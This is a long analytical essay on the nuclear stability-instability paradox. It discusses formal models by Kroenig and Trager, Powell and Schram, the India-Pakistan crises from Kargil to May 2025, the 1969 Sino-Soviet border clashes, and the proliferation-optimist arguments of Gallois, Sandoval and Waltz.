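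Once a conventional war begins, each side chooses whether to launch a nuclear first strike. State 1's strike wins the war with probability *b*₁ and leaves State 1 with damage of *N*(1 − *b*₁), where *N* is the damage from a nuclear war in which the strike fails completely. The same formulas apply to State 2, with *b*₂ in place of *b*₁. A more effective first strike is therefore more likely to win the war and leaves the attacker with less damage.

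Suppose State 1 is dissatisfied, in the sense that its chance of winning is greater than its present share. Conventional war then happens only if all three of these hold:

- State 1 gains from it: *p* − *c*₁ > *q*
- State 1 does not prefer a nuclear first strike: *p* − *c*₁ ≥ *b*₁ − *N*(1 − *b*₁)
- State 2 does not prefer one either: 1 − *p* − *c*₂ ≥ *b*₂ − *N*(1 − *b*₂)

If either of the last two conditions fails, both governments can see that a conventional war would turn nuclear at once, because a state that expects to be struck would rather strike first, even if its strike would work badly. Both prefer the status quo to nuclear war, so neither starts a conventional war.

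Suppose State 1 holds 0.4 and has a 0.6 chance of winning, each side's war costs are equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and *N* is 10. State 1 gains from war only if its costs are below 0.2, which happens 20 percent of the time. If its own first strike has a 0.5 chance of success, that strike is worth 0.5 − 5, or −4.5, so State 1 never prefers it to conventional war. The outcome then depends on how well State 2 could disarm State 1.

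| State 2's chance of first-strike success | Value to State 2 of striking first | State 2 prefers conventional war | Chance of conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.5 | Always | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | If its costs are 0.5 or less | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | Never | 0 |

In the bottom row, State 1's arsenal is so vulnerable that it won't risk starting even a small war. If it hides its missiles in submarines and State 2's chance of success drops to 0.5, State 1 goes to war whenever its costs are low enough.

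The chance of conventional war changes only within a narrow range. With these numbers, it stays at 0.2 until State 2's first strike is about 85 percent likely to succeed, then falls to zero at about 95 percent. If nuclear war means a loss of 100 instead of 10, the drop occurs between about 98.4 and 99.4 percent. With a loss that large, even a small chance that a first strike will fail produces the full paradox, and making a fairly secure arsenal more secure has no further effect. The model therefore implies a difference between states that could almost certainly disarm their rival and all others, but gives little reason to expect disputes to rise steadily as arsenals grow.

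Nuclear war never occurs in this version of the game, because both governments foresee it and avoid the fight that would lead to it. Taken literally, the model makes an unstable nuclear balance look attractive, since it prevents conventional wars without causing nuclear ones. Kroenig and Trager don't recommend such a balance; they would put preventing nuclear war first and strengthen conventional forces to deal with the smaller conflicts that stability allows. But the case for stability has to rest on accidents and misjudgements, which their model leaves out because its players are perfectly informed.

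The game also has a second equilibrium, in which each side expects the other to launch nuclear weapons if anyone disturbs the status quo, so neither side disturbs it. Kroenig and Trager set it aside because nuclear states have fought small conflicts with each other. That is reasonable, but it means they used the historical record to choose between two equilibria that the theory allows.

### Testing it on nuclear pairs

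Kroenig and Trager then compared pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1950 to 1992. They counted each pair once per year, which gave 624 observations, 46 of them with a militarised dispute. They called a pair stable if each state could deliver a nuclear weapon to the other's homeland.

| Type of pair | Years with a dispute | Years without | Share with a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 32 | 274 | 10% |
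| Unstable | 14 | 304 | 4% |

In the raw figures, stable pairs had disputes about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones. After adjusting for distance, military and economic strength, democracy and trade, Kroenig and Trager estimated that moving from instability to stability raised the yearly probability of a dispute by about 950 percent, from 0.0005 (one in 2,000) to 0.005 (one in 200). Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95 percent ranges from almost zero to 0.004 for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 0.034 for stable ones. The data therefore support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

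The bigger difficulty is that the draft codes two rivals as a stable pair once each can reach the other's homeland. Wohlstetter argued in 1958 that this is not the same as being able to do so after a first strike. By the draft's dates, the United States and the Soviet Union became a stable pair in 1956, so the Cuban missile crisis counts as a dispute under stability. The draft dates China's ability to reach the Soviet Union to 1975, so their border fighting in 1969 counts as a dispute under instability. Many historians would say that neither pair had two secure second-strike forces when these disputes took place.

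Kroenig and Trager tried two other measures. One also treated a pair of states as unstable if either had at least 75 percent of the pair's warheads, and the other scored pairs from 0 to 5 by the size and variety of their arsenals. More stable pairs had more disputes on both measures, so the result is less likely to depend on one arbitrary cut-off. But warhead counts don't show how many weapons would survive an attack.

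The sample is also small. The draft lists nine nuclear states, which make at most 36 pairs, and successive years of American-Soviet rivalry are hardly independent observations. The disputes include threats and shows of force, so many of the 46 were not wars. The data end in 1992 and cover only about three years of India and Pakistan as a nuclear pair. They miss the Kargil war of 1999 and all the later crises between the two countries, up to 2025, that *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists.

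Hostility could also produce both the weapons and the disputes. Two states that expect to quarrel have more reason to build missiles that can reach each other. To separate cause from effect, Kroenig and Trager looked for something that affects arsenals without affecting disputes. They found nothing suitable and used two weaker checks instead.

They first allowed for how likely each pair was to become stable, given the two states' overall strength, which lowered the estimated increase to about 400 percent. But a state's strength is a poor guide to who its enemies are, so this check may miss hostility between the two states. They also reran the test without the American-Soviet and Indian-Pakistani pairs. The effect remained statistically significant, although the coefficient dropped from about 1.05 to 0.32. However, the results table lists 624 observations for this test, the same as for the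 full sample, which cannot be right if they removed two pairs.

Taken together, the figures suggest that nuclear states able to hit each other had more disputes in those decades than nuclear states that could not. They don't establish that secure second-strike forces caused the disputes, and they are even weaker evidence about wars.

### Powell's trade-off between power and risk

In Kroenig and Trager's game, nuclear war begins only when a government chooses it. Robert Powell, who had earlier modelled crises as auctions in risk, instead used Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" to study how much force states choose to use. According to *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), the Saltzman Institute's notice for one of his lectures, a state that uses more of its military power is more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also makes them more likely to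 get out of control.

Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, calls a nuclear balance less stable when each extra unit of force adds more nuclear risk. He found that a less stable balance makes conflict at high levels of violence less likely and conflict at lower levels more likely.

Suppose a state wants a prize worth 1 and would lose 20 in a nuclear war. If the war stays conventional, a small attack wins the prize 40 percent of the time and a large attack 80 percent of the time. If the state does not attack, it gets 0.

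| Nuclear risk of a small and a large attack | Value of small attack | Value of large attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.5% | 0.38 | 0.70 | Large attack |
| 1% and 5% | 0.20 | −0.24 | Small attack |
| 3% and 15% | −0.21 | −2.32 | No attack |

The balance is less stable in the middle row than in the top row, and a small war occurs instead of a large one. In the bottom row, the risk is high enough to prevent both, which resembles Kapur's point that only a moderate danger encourages provocation.

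Powell agrees with Kroenig and Trager that a more stable nuclear balance makes large conventional wars more likely, but he reaches the opposite conclusion about small ones. In their model, instability removes the temptation to fight at all, while in his, states still fight but at a lower level, where the risk seems tolerable. Kroenig and Trager put every militarised dispute in one category, so their count cannot be used to test one prediction against the other.

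Powell also found that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. This would help explain why states with large armies sometimes keep most of their troops out of a confrontation.

### Schram on long and short wars

The trade-off need not always favour restraint, because a bigger force can end a war sooner. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models nuclear danger as growing with the length of a conventional war. The longer two armies fight, the more chances there are for a false warning, a misread map or an attack on a command post that also controls nuclear weapons, and evenly matched armies tend to fight longest.

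In the model, a defender decides how much to spend on conventional forces, and this sets its chance of victory, *p*. A challenger then decides whether to make a grab for some asset, and the defender decides whether to fight or give way. If they fight, the chance that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is:

*n* ÷ (*n* + *α* ÷ (*p*(1 − *p*)))

Here *n* is the rate at which a war might turn nuclear by accident, and *α* sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. If, for illustration, *n* is 0.1 and *α* is 1, an even fight (*p* = 0.5) has a 2.4 percent chance of going nuclear, compared with 0.9 percent for a lopsided one (*p* = 0.9 or 0.1).

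More conventional force can therefore raise the nuclear risk if it makes the fight more even, or lower it if it makes the fight more one-sided. Schram expects fewer wars in the nuclear era as a result but, in some cases, more aggressive ones. In his reading, the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India acted decisively in Kashmir in 2019 because a drawn-out conflict would have been more dangerous.

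In the model, nuclear instability can also weaken deterrence. Suppose that a nuclear exchange would do the defender harm equal to 20 times the asset's value, and ignore the other costs of fighting. With the numbers above, an evenly matched defender gets exactly as much from fighting as from giving way. If the accident rate rises any further, the defender prefers to give way, and a challenger who knows this can take the asset without a fight. A defender with a 0.9 chance of victory would still gain 0.71 of the asset's value by fighting, so it can deter the challenge, but only by paying for a bigger army, even though nuclear risk had seemed to make defence cheaper. Schram uses this result to explain why the Eisenhower administration struggled to replace conventional forces with nuclear ones.

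Two of Schram's assumptions call for caution. A very large opening attack may be more likely than a slow war to provoke a nuclear reply, even if it would end the fighting sooner, but he leaves that possibility to later research. He also assumes that only the defender arms, and says that some of his results can fail if the challenger arms as well.

### When the paradox reverses

Kroenig and Trager accept that their result can reverse when escalation happens by chance. An unstable nuclear balance may discourage the stronger army from pressing its advantage, which makes fighting more attractive to the weaker side. They expect such cases to be exceptions, but Kapur's account of Pakistan relies on much the same mechanism, and Pakistan and India are the nuclear pair people cite most often in support of the paradox.

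Uncertainty about resolve can also reverse the result, as in Powell's model of missile defence. A nuclear advantage can embolden one state more than it restrains the other, making both conventional and nuclear conflict more likely.

The standard version also assumes capable and well-informed leaders. Michael Krepon, in an essay for the Stimson Center, points out that nuclear weapons keep small conflicts small only if governments can communicate reliably, believe what they hear and interpret it correctly. Extremists who would welcome a crisis can also cause a conflict to escalate. Leaders may still start a small war because they expect it to stay small, but these risks make that expectation more likely to be wrong.

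### Which crises fit the paradox

Some political scientists therefore sort nuclear crises into four types, based on whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether the leaders can control how the crisis escalates.

| Type of crisis | Reason to use nuclear weapons first? | Can leaders control escalation? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | Little | Yes | India and China at Doklam, 2017 |
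| Staircase | Strong | Yes | India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 |
| Brinkmanship | Little | No | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | No | A future crisis between the United States and North Korea |

The standard paradox belongs in the top row. At Doklam, a plateau that China and Bhutan both claim, Indian and Chinese troops confronted each other with little prospect of nuclear use. In such a crisis, conventional strength should matter more than the number of warheads, and leaders should be willing to enter one even over modest stakes.

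In a staircase crisis, leaders could escalate to nuclear use through a series of deliberate steps. Kargil fits because Pakistan threatened to use nuclear weapons first to make up for its weaker army, while both governments kept the fighting limited. Kargil is often cited as an example of the paradox, but it therefore falls outside the conditions in which the standard version should work. During the Cuban missile crisis, neither leader had much to gain from firing first, but both could have lost control of events at sea and in the air. In a firestorm crisis, either a decision or an accident could quickly lead to nuclear war, so governments should avoid one unless something vital is at stake.

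This sorting also helps explain why statistical studies disagree. If leaders enter safer crises more readily, those crises will dominate any dataset, and nuclear weapons will seem to matter less than they do in the few truly dangerous ones.

Even in a controllable crisis, a state may find it hard to profit from a limited war. *Threading the Needle*, an article on the use of conventional force against nuclear rivals, argues that the attacker needs a second-strike force strong enough to make nuclear escalation a poor choice for its rival. The attacker also needs a conventional operation that can win despite limits on its location, targets, force and duration. Because the limits that keep a war small also make it harder to win, the article argues that good opportunities are likely to be rare.

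*The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) concludes that a limited conventional war is more likely in the seas of East Asia than a land war was in Cold War Europe, and that such a war might escalate to a limited nuclear one.

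## India and Pakistan, and other fighting between nuclear states

India and Pakistan have fought each other more often than any other two nuclear states. They also fought before either had a usable bomb, which allows a rough comparison of their rivalry with and without nuclear weapons.

### The record since 1947

Both countries claim all of Kashmir, and each has governed part of it since their first war. The ceasefire line between the two parts is now called the Line of Control.

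| Conflict | Trigger | Furthest use of force | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–48 | Tribal fighters from Pakistan invaded Kashmir | War inside Kashmir | About 3,500 soldiers |
| 1965 | Pakistan sent infiltrators to start a revolt in Kashmir | India invaded towards Lahore | About 7,000 soldiers |
| 1971 | Civil war in East Pakistan | India conquered East Pakistan, now Bangladesh | About 11,000 soldiers |
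| Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized heights on India's side of the line | India fought only on its own side | About 1,200 soldiers |
| 2001–02 | Gunmen attacked India's parliament | Nearly a million troops at the border, no invasion | 34 in a later attack on an army camp |
| 2008 | Ten gunmen attacked Mumbai | No Indian strike | 174 in Mumbai |
| 2016 | Militants attacked an army camp at Uri | Indian commandos crossed the line | 19 Indian soldiers at Uri, 2 Pakistani soldiers |
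| 2019 | A suicide bomber hit a convoy at Pulwama | Indian air strike at Balakot, outside Kashmir | At least 40 Indian paramilitaries at Pulwama |
| 2025 | Gunmen killed tourists near Pahalgam | Missiles and drones deep into both countries | 26 near Pahalgam, then fewer than 200 |

The figures for the four wars are rounded from the Correlates of War project, a standard database. They leave out civilian deaths, including the hundreds of thousands in East Pakistan in 1971.

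Since both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, their wars have been smaller. But they had gone 27 years without a war before the tests, and the Kargil war began within a year of them. However, both countries developed nuclear capabilities during those 27 years. India tested a device in 1974, both could probably assemble a bomb by about 1990, and each made some nuclear signals in the crises of 1987 and 1990. From 1989 onwards, an insurgency that Pakistan supported in Indian-administered Kashmir also killed tens of thousands of people, and counts of fighting between the two armies leave out most of those deaths.

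### From Kargil to Balakot

Rakesh Sood, a former Indian diplomat, describes the crises since 1998 in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*. At Kargil, Pakistani soldiers occupied heights overlooking the road that supplies Indian forces in Ladakh. Pakistan insisted that they were Kashmiri militants, although Indian intelligence had intercepted phone calls in which Pakistan's army chief, Pervez Musharraf, discussed the operation. India attacked uphill and used its air force, but ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control. Pakistan's foreign secretary said Pakistan would not hesitate to use "any weapon in our arsenal", and a spokesman then denied that he had meant nuclear weapons. In July Pakistan's prime minister flew to Washington for help, but President Clinton told him to withdraw the troops.

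In the 2001–02 crisis, India's main formations took more than a month to reach the border, and Pakistan had its troops in place sooner. Brajesh Mishra, then India's national security adviser, later said he had been fairly certain that Pakistan would threaten to use nuclear weapons if India crossed the border, though he doubted it would use them. The crisis eased after an American envoy obtained Musharraf's promise to stop militants from crossing into Indian Kashmir.

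Indian strategists then began to discuss "Cold Start", a plan for quick, shallow invasions that would stop short of provoking a nuclear reply. India said it had not adopted the plan, but Pakistan used it to justify the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of only 70 kilometres.

India did not retaliate with force after the Mumbai attack. Some officials told Sood they thought Pakistan's policy of using nuclear weapons first had deterred India. Others said India couldn't hit the militants' leaders without killing bystanders, so it relied on American pressure.

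Narendra Modi's government, which took office in 2014, chose to strike back. In 2016 Indian commandos crossed the Line of Control at five points and returned before dawn. India announced the raid, but Pakistan denied that it had happened and so did not need to retaliate. In 2019 Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant training camp at Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. The next day Pakistan sent its own aircraft across the line and captured an Indian pilot. A Pakistani spokesman drew attention to a meeting of the authority that controls the country's nuclear weapons. According to Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, American diplomats spent several hours convincing each government that the other was not preparing for nuclear war. Pakistan then returned the pilot.

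### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist area in Indian-administered Kashmir. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and later withdrew the claim. India blamed Pakistan and suspended their treaty on sharing the Indus rivers. Pakistan called the massacre a "false flag" operation and offered to join an investigation, but India refused. Christopher Clary, a political scientist, notes in the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) that India released little evidence linking Pakistan to the group. Most foreign governments accepted the accusation anyway because of Pakistan's long record of supporting militants.

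Soon after one in the morning on 7 May, India struck nine sites it described as terrorist camps. Five were in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and four in Punjab, Pakistan's political and military heartland. Two of the Punjab targets, at Muridke and Bahawalpur, were the deepest India had attacked there since 1971. India used cruise missiles against Pakistan for the first time, but avoided military targets to show restraint. India claimed to have killed more than 100 terrorists, while Pakistan reported 40 civilian deaths. Pakistan also claimed to have shot down six Indian jets, but Clary found evidence for up to four. He suggests that India's restraint may have contributed to the losses, because a safer operation would have begun by attacking Pakistan's air defences.

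Both sides could have claimed success and stopped there. But according to the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict*, Pakistan sent drones against 15 places in India that night and drones and missiles against 36 the next day. India replied with drone attacks on air-defence radars, including one in Lahore. Pakistan's military publicly denied the first wave of drones, so many Pakistanis saw the Indian reply as fresh aggression.

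On the night of 9–10 May, India hit at least eleven military sites, most of them air bases. Pakistan fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India for the first time, with little visible effect. One of India's targets was the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's nuclear operations. Pakistan's foreign minister told Reuters that this strike had left his country no option but to retaliate, but India appears to have intercepted a Pakistani missile two or three hours before the strike. Clary doubts that either government could have known whose turn it was to retaliate.

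Nuclear signals were weaker than in many earlier crises. On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the National Command Authority, which decides on nuclear use, but about three hours later the defence minister said no meeting was planned. American officials had become alarmed the day before, and Vice President Vance, who had just called the war "none of our business", telephoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. The intelligence behind that call is still secret, but it may have concerned Pakistani missile preparations or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces. The Indian Air Force denied rumours that India had bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and almost no evidence supports them.

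The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke to Pakistan's army chief early on 10 May and then to India's foreign minister. Pakistan's head of military operations meanwhile called his Indian counterpart, who didn't pick up at first. The two officers agreed on a ceasefire at 3:30 p.m. Indian time. President Trump announced it before either government did and credited American mediation. India insisted the two militaries had settled it between themselves.

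Kimball and Liang (2025), in *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange*, called the May 2025 fighting the worst direct violence between the two countries since Kargil. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, called it the most severe confrontation since 1971. The first description is right in terms of deaths, since Kargil killed several times as many people, but the second is right in terms of geographic reach, since the fighting at Kargil stayed in one stretch of mountains.

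### What each side believes it proved

McClafferty interviewed 30 experts and former officials from India and Pakistan. Indian analysts believe India showed it could punish Pakistan with conventional weapons without causing nuclear escalation. Modi called this a "new normal", said India would not give in to "nuclear blackmail", and promised to treat governments that sponsor terrorism the same as the terrorists. Pakistani analysts believe their counterstrikes denied India the freedom to punish Pakistan in this way. Both governments may take larger risks in the next crisis if they think they controlled the last one.

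India had not struck Pakistan again by the autumn of 2026. In July, Indian and Pakistani troops exchanged fire for about two hours in the Rajouri sector of the Line of Control. The Indian broadcaster NDTV called this the first major breach of the ceasefire, according to Kunitsyna (2026) of the Russian news site Vesti. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said in September that the country was ready for "every kind of strike" (Hindustan Times, *India ready for ‘every kind of strike’ against terrorism*, 2026). In October he threatened Pakistan with a bigger strike if terror attacks continued (Open Magazine, *Rajnath Singh warns Pakistan of a bigger strike if terror attacks continue*, 2026).

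### Ganguly and Kapur on what the bomb changed

Sumit Ganguly and Paul Kapur interpret this record in opposing ways in *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb* (2010). Ganguly credits nuclear weapons with keeping the conflicts small. In 1965 India responded to infiltration in Kashmir by invading Pakistan, but in 1999 it responded to a similar provocation by fighting uphill on its own side of the Line of Control, and lost many soldiers. He attributes the quarrel to Kashmir and to Pakistani politics, both of which long predate the two countries' nuclear weapons.

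Kapur thinks nuclear weapons helped cause the conflicts between India and Pakistan. In his view, the danger of escalation emboldened Pakistan at Kargil, which is the reverse of the classic stability-instability paradox. He gives other reasons for India's restraint: in 1999 it wanted foreign sympathy and believed it could win without crossing the Line of Control, and in 2002 it faced American pressure and had lost the advantage of surprise.

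The two accounts conflict less than the debate suggests, since Ganguly mostly explains why the conflicts stayed small and Kapur mostly explains why they began. Mishra's recollection supports Ganguly's view of 2002. It doesn't count against Kapur's central claim, because if Pakistan relied on India's fear of nuclear war, it would have been right to do so.

Records of Pakistani decisions would be better evidence. Kapur would have a strong case if they showed that leaders rejected a plan like Kargil before the 1998 nuclear tests because India might invade, then approved it because the bomb made an invasion unlikely. Benazir Bhutto, a former prime minister, said that she had turned down such a plan from Musharraf in the 1990s. Her account fits Kapur's timing, but it also shows that the ambition was older than the tests. Musharraf compared Kargil to India's seizure of the Siachen glacier in 1984,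 which suggests that a wish for revenge also played a part.

The attacks since 2016 offer another test of Kapur's and Ganguly's explanations. India has shown that fear of nuclear war no longer prevents it from striking back, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons protect it less than they did. If Kapur is right, Pakistan should now sponsor fewer attacks, whereas attacks continuing at the same rate would support Ganguly's emphasis on the underlying dispute. But three major attacks in Kashmir in nine years are too few to show a trend, and an attack is evidence about Pakistan's calculations only if its government or army was behind it.

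India's behaviour looks more like the classic stability-instability paradox. The Modern War Institute at West Point said the May 2025 fighting appeared to validate the paradox, because both sides had limited aims and neither expected nuclear war. According to McClafferty, most Pakistani experts reject this reading because their country's nuclear policy is meant to leave no room for conventional war. Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar, argued in the Belfer Center's *Escalation Gone Meta* that the two countries have almost no room to contain a conflict once they cross certain thresholds. Both mechanisms could operate in one crisis, with Pakistan relying on India to fear escalation and India acting because it thinks escalation can be controlled. This is dangerous because at least one of them must be misjudging the risk.

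### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

The other main case began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a small island in the Ussuri River, and killed about 30 of them. Soviet forces used tanks and rocket artillery in a larger battle on 15 March. About 60 Soviet soldiers died in the March fighting, and estimates of Chinese deaths range from a few dozen to several hundred. In August, Soviet troops destroyed a Chinese patrol in Xinjiang.

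Soviet officials then hinted that they might use nuclear weapons, and one of their diplomats asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September. China's leaders still feared a surprise attack and left the capital in October, shortly before border talks began.

This case does not fit the classic paradox well, because China's arsenal was still too weak for a stable nuclear balance. As in Kapur's account of Pakistan, the weaker side struck first. But many historians think Mao wanted to warn off the Soviet Union, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before, and to rally his own people. They have found little sign that he relied on China's few bombs for protection. The Soviet nuclear threats seem to have frightened his government into talks, so the stronger nuclear power gained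 from the risk of escalation.

Clary lists only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: China and the Soviet Union in 1969, and India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999 and again in May 2025. He leaves out the 2020 clashes between India and China, which killed more than twenty soldiers, because nobody fired a gun. Most of them died from blows, falls or cold.

### Deterrence, mediation or luck

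Nobody used a nuclear weapon in any of these conflicts. Deterrence is the best explanation for why neither India nor Pakistan has attempted a large invasion since 1998. India had carried out two in the previous 33 years, and Mishra described the risk of all-out war as a reason for caution. Deterrence explains the smaller limits on how they fight less well. In 2025 both air forces kept their piloted aircraft in their own airspace, which Clary attributes to the other side's air defences. The three earlier wars were also limited. Each ended within weeks or months because of outside pressure, exhaustion or a decisive result, and neither side tried to destroy the other.

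New weapons may also explain why India's attacks have reached deeper into Pakistan. In 2008 some officials thought India could not carry out precise strikes, but by 2025 it had missiles that could hit a chosen building in Pakistani Punjab from Indian airspace. India might therefore have acted differently in 2025 than in 2008 even if its government's view of nuclear risk had not changed.

American diplomats helped to end every crisis except that of 2016, which ended without them because Pakistan denied the raid. The Soviet Union and China also began talks in 1969 without a mediator. Mediation therefore isn't always necessary, although Clary thinks it mattered a great deal in the final hours of the 2025 crisis. It is also partly a result of the nuclear danger, which brings Washington in. The Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis* warns that governments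 may take greater risks if they expect an outsider to stop the fighting. Vance's first reaction in 2025 suggests that they can't count on Washington to do so.

Luck is harder to rule out. If each of the six crises since 1998 had an independent 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, there would still have been a 53 percent chance that all six ended safely. Even at a risk of 39 percent per crisis, that chance would have been about one in twenty. The true risk was probably far lower, because leaders on both sides took care to limit their attacks. But six safe endings are too few to confirm this, so the judgement depends on studying what the leaders did at places such as Nur Khan, where a missile that missed by a mile could have hit Pakistan's nuclear headquarters.

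## The case that more nuclear states would mean fewer wars

The idea that nuclear weapons could protect a weak country from a strong one is almost as old as the bomb. In an October 1945 article, the French admiral Raoul Castex wrote that weak nations would have atomic bombs, as strong ones would. They might have fewer, but he thought this would matter little because each weapon was so powerful. Le Rubicon's *Défense européenne vers la fin d'une dissuasion française chimiquement pure* (2024) traces the French theory of the atom's "equalising power" to his article. Later writers built on this theory to argue that a world with more nuclear states would have fewer wars.

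### Gallois and the price of conquering Switzerland

In *Conséquences stratégiques et politiques de l'existence d'armes de destruction massive* (1962), Pierre Gallois, a retired French general who helped shape his country's nuclear doctrine, compared what an aggressor could win with what it would lose. He pointed out that a large country could always conquer a small one if it was willing to lose tens of thousands of soldiers. But if Switzerland had even a few nuclear weapons, it could do more damage to an invader than conquering it was worth. He called this "proportional deterrence". Soviet leaders might accept huge losses to remove the United States from their path, so the United States needed a huge arsenal. A smaller country was worth less to an aggressor, so it could manage with fewer weapons.

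Gallois estimated that an attacker needed 10 to 20 missiles to have a 90 percent chance of destroying one missile in a concrete silo, so destroying 800 American missiles would take 8,000 to 16,000. A victim firing back at cities would need only one or two large warheads per city. He therefore thought a country with 50 missiles could deter one with 100.

That advantage has shrunk. Gallois's estimate implies that each attacking missile had an 11 to 21 percent chance of destroying a silo. Lieber and Press's 2017 estimate for an American submarine warhead is several times higher, so one or two warheads could now replace Gallois's 10 to 20 missiles. Since a missile can carry several warheads, an attacker may need fewer missiles than it destroys. Gallois allowed that new technology might upset his conclusions, and his arithmetic now holds mainly for weapons that the attacker can't find.

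Gallois also thought nuclear guarantees to allies were not credible. A government might risk national destruction to defend its own territory, but was unlikely to do so for an ally's. He cited Christian Herter, who said in 1959, as the new US Secretary of State, that he could not imagine a president using nuclear weapons unless Americans' safety was at stake. Gallois concluded that the world was dividing into nuclear "sanctuaries" and unarmed countries, whose territory a bold power could seize with little risk.

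Gallois's doubt about American guarantees also applies, less strongly, to Switzerland's own threat. He estimated that five or six missiles would devastate the country, so a Swiss government that fired at Soviet cities would invite its people's destruction, while surrender would leave most of them alive. Denmark gave in to Germany within hours in 1940. Gallois could reply that an attacker can't count on surrender, but the same reasoning supports American guarantees, since an attacker can't count on Washington to stand aside either.

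Kenneth Waltz later made that point. He thought the United States "might well retaliate" for a major attack on a NATO country, and that this possibility was enough to deter one. If he was right, American allies have less to gain from nuclear weapons of their own. But Esperne, in a University of Chicago thesis, describes allies in Europe and Asia who now fear that Washington may abandon them. France has moved away from Gallois's position. *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* quotes President Macron's statement that France's vital interests "now have a European dimension", a view he repeated in 2024. If Gallois's argument about American promises is right, there is reason to doubt French ones too.

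### Sandoval's porcupine

Robert Sandoval gave the argument its best-known image in 1976. He wrote that a country that had no designs on its neighbours and defended its borders with nuclear firepower could "walk like a porcupine through the forests of international affairs" (quoted in Woods, 2002, *Reflections on nuclear optimism*).

Gallois relied on punishment, whereas Sandoval had in mind something closer to denial, with nuclear weapons stopping an invasion at the border. The defender would have to explode them on or near its own soil, and keep them so close to the front that officers might have to choose between firing them and losing them. The porcupine comparison also assumes that the weapons' owner doesn't want to take land. Nuclear weapons may help a state do that, if Kapur is right that Pakistan's arsenal emboldened it to seize the heights at Kargil.

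### Waltz's premises and the objections to them

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, turned these ideas into a general theory. He assumes that states must protect themselves because no world government will, and that rulers want their countries to survive so that they can go on ruling them. His theory requires rulers to dread catastrophe, but not to be rational.

Hitler is the hard case for this argument. Waltz thought nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred him in the 1930s, when he took calculated risks, but admitted that a nuclear-armed Hitler might easily have fired his weapons in 1945, whatever the consequences for Germany. Still, Waltz thought Hitler's subordinates might have disobeyed, as they apparently did when he ordered gas attacks that year, and that no enemy would push a nuclear state to the point of total defeat. This second answer has a serious drawback,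 because Hitler could have stayed in power if the Allies had stopped at the German border for fear of a German bomb.

Waltz also expected fewer wars to begin by mistake. In 1914 both France and Germany hoped to win, and in 1941 Japan attacked the United States counting on a series of events that was possible but unlikely. The outcome of a conventional war is hard to predict because so much depends on allies, morale and luck. But a government does not need a close estimate of its enemy's forces to see that ten warheads could wreck ten cities.

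Nuclear weapons make the damage of a nuclear war easy to foresee, but not which actions would start one. In May 2025 India and Pakistan knew what each other's warheads could do, but they probably could not tell which of them was next to retaliate. Waltz's confidence was also based partly on the Cold War. He thought two great powers could judge each other's strength more easily than several could, and he expected the world to go on having two, but the Soviet Union collapsed ten years later.

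His next premise is that states able to punish any invader don't need buffer zones or room to retreat, so nuclear deterrence should remove a major cause of war. But this covers only wars that states fight for security, and India and Pakistan want Kashmir for other reasons as well. Russia also fits the premise poorly, because it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal and still annexed Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. Mearsheimer (2014), in *Why the Ukraine Crisis Is the West's Fault*, argued that the United States and its European allies had provoked Russia. If he is right, Russian leaders felt they needed a buffer despite their thousands of warheads; otherwise, they had some other reason to take land, which nuclear weapons did not remove.

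Waltz expected the defender to prevail in a contest of nerves, because a country usually values its own territory more than an attacker values taking it. He conceded that this reasoning fails where ownership is disputed ("deterrent writs do not run"), and he quoted another scholar's remark that Israel would hardly commit national suicide to keep Hebron or Mount Hermon. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-occupied land in 1973, although Israel probably had nuclear weapons by then, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from nuclear-armed Britain in 1982. States often fight over land that both claim, so Waltz's argument does not cover many of the wars that the theory would need to prevent.

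Finally, Waltz argued that a small force is enough to deter an attack. More than a quarter of Egypt's people lived in four cities, and more than a quarter of Syria's in three. No government would risk losing them by launching a first strike that might miss a few bombs. In 1962 American air commanders promised to destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but would not guarantee the rest. A new nuclear state could make a first strike even less certain by deploying ten real weapons and ten dummies, and letting its rivals suspect that it had more.

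The Cuban example supports Waltz, since Kennedy decided against the strike. But his case depends on states being able to hide their weapons, which has become harder since 1981, especially for poor states with rich enemies.

### What a safe force needs, and how fast weapons should spread

Waltz set three requirements for a nuclear force that deters without causing a war:

- Part of it must appear able to survive an attack and strike back.
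- Its survival must not depend on firing early, in response to what may be a false alarm.
- Nobody must be able to set off a weapon by accident or without authority.

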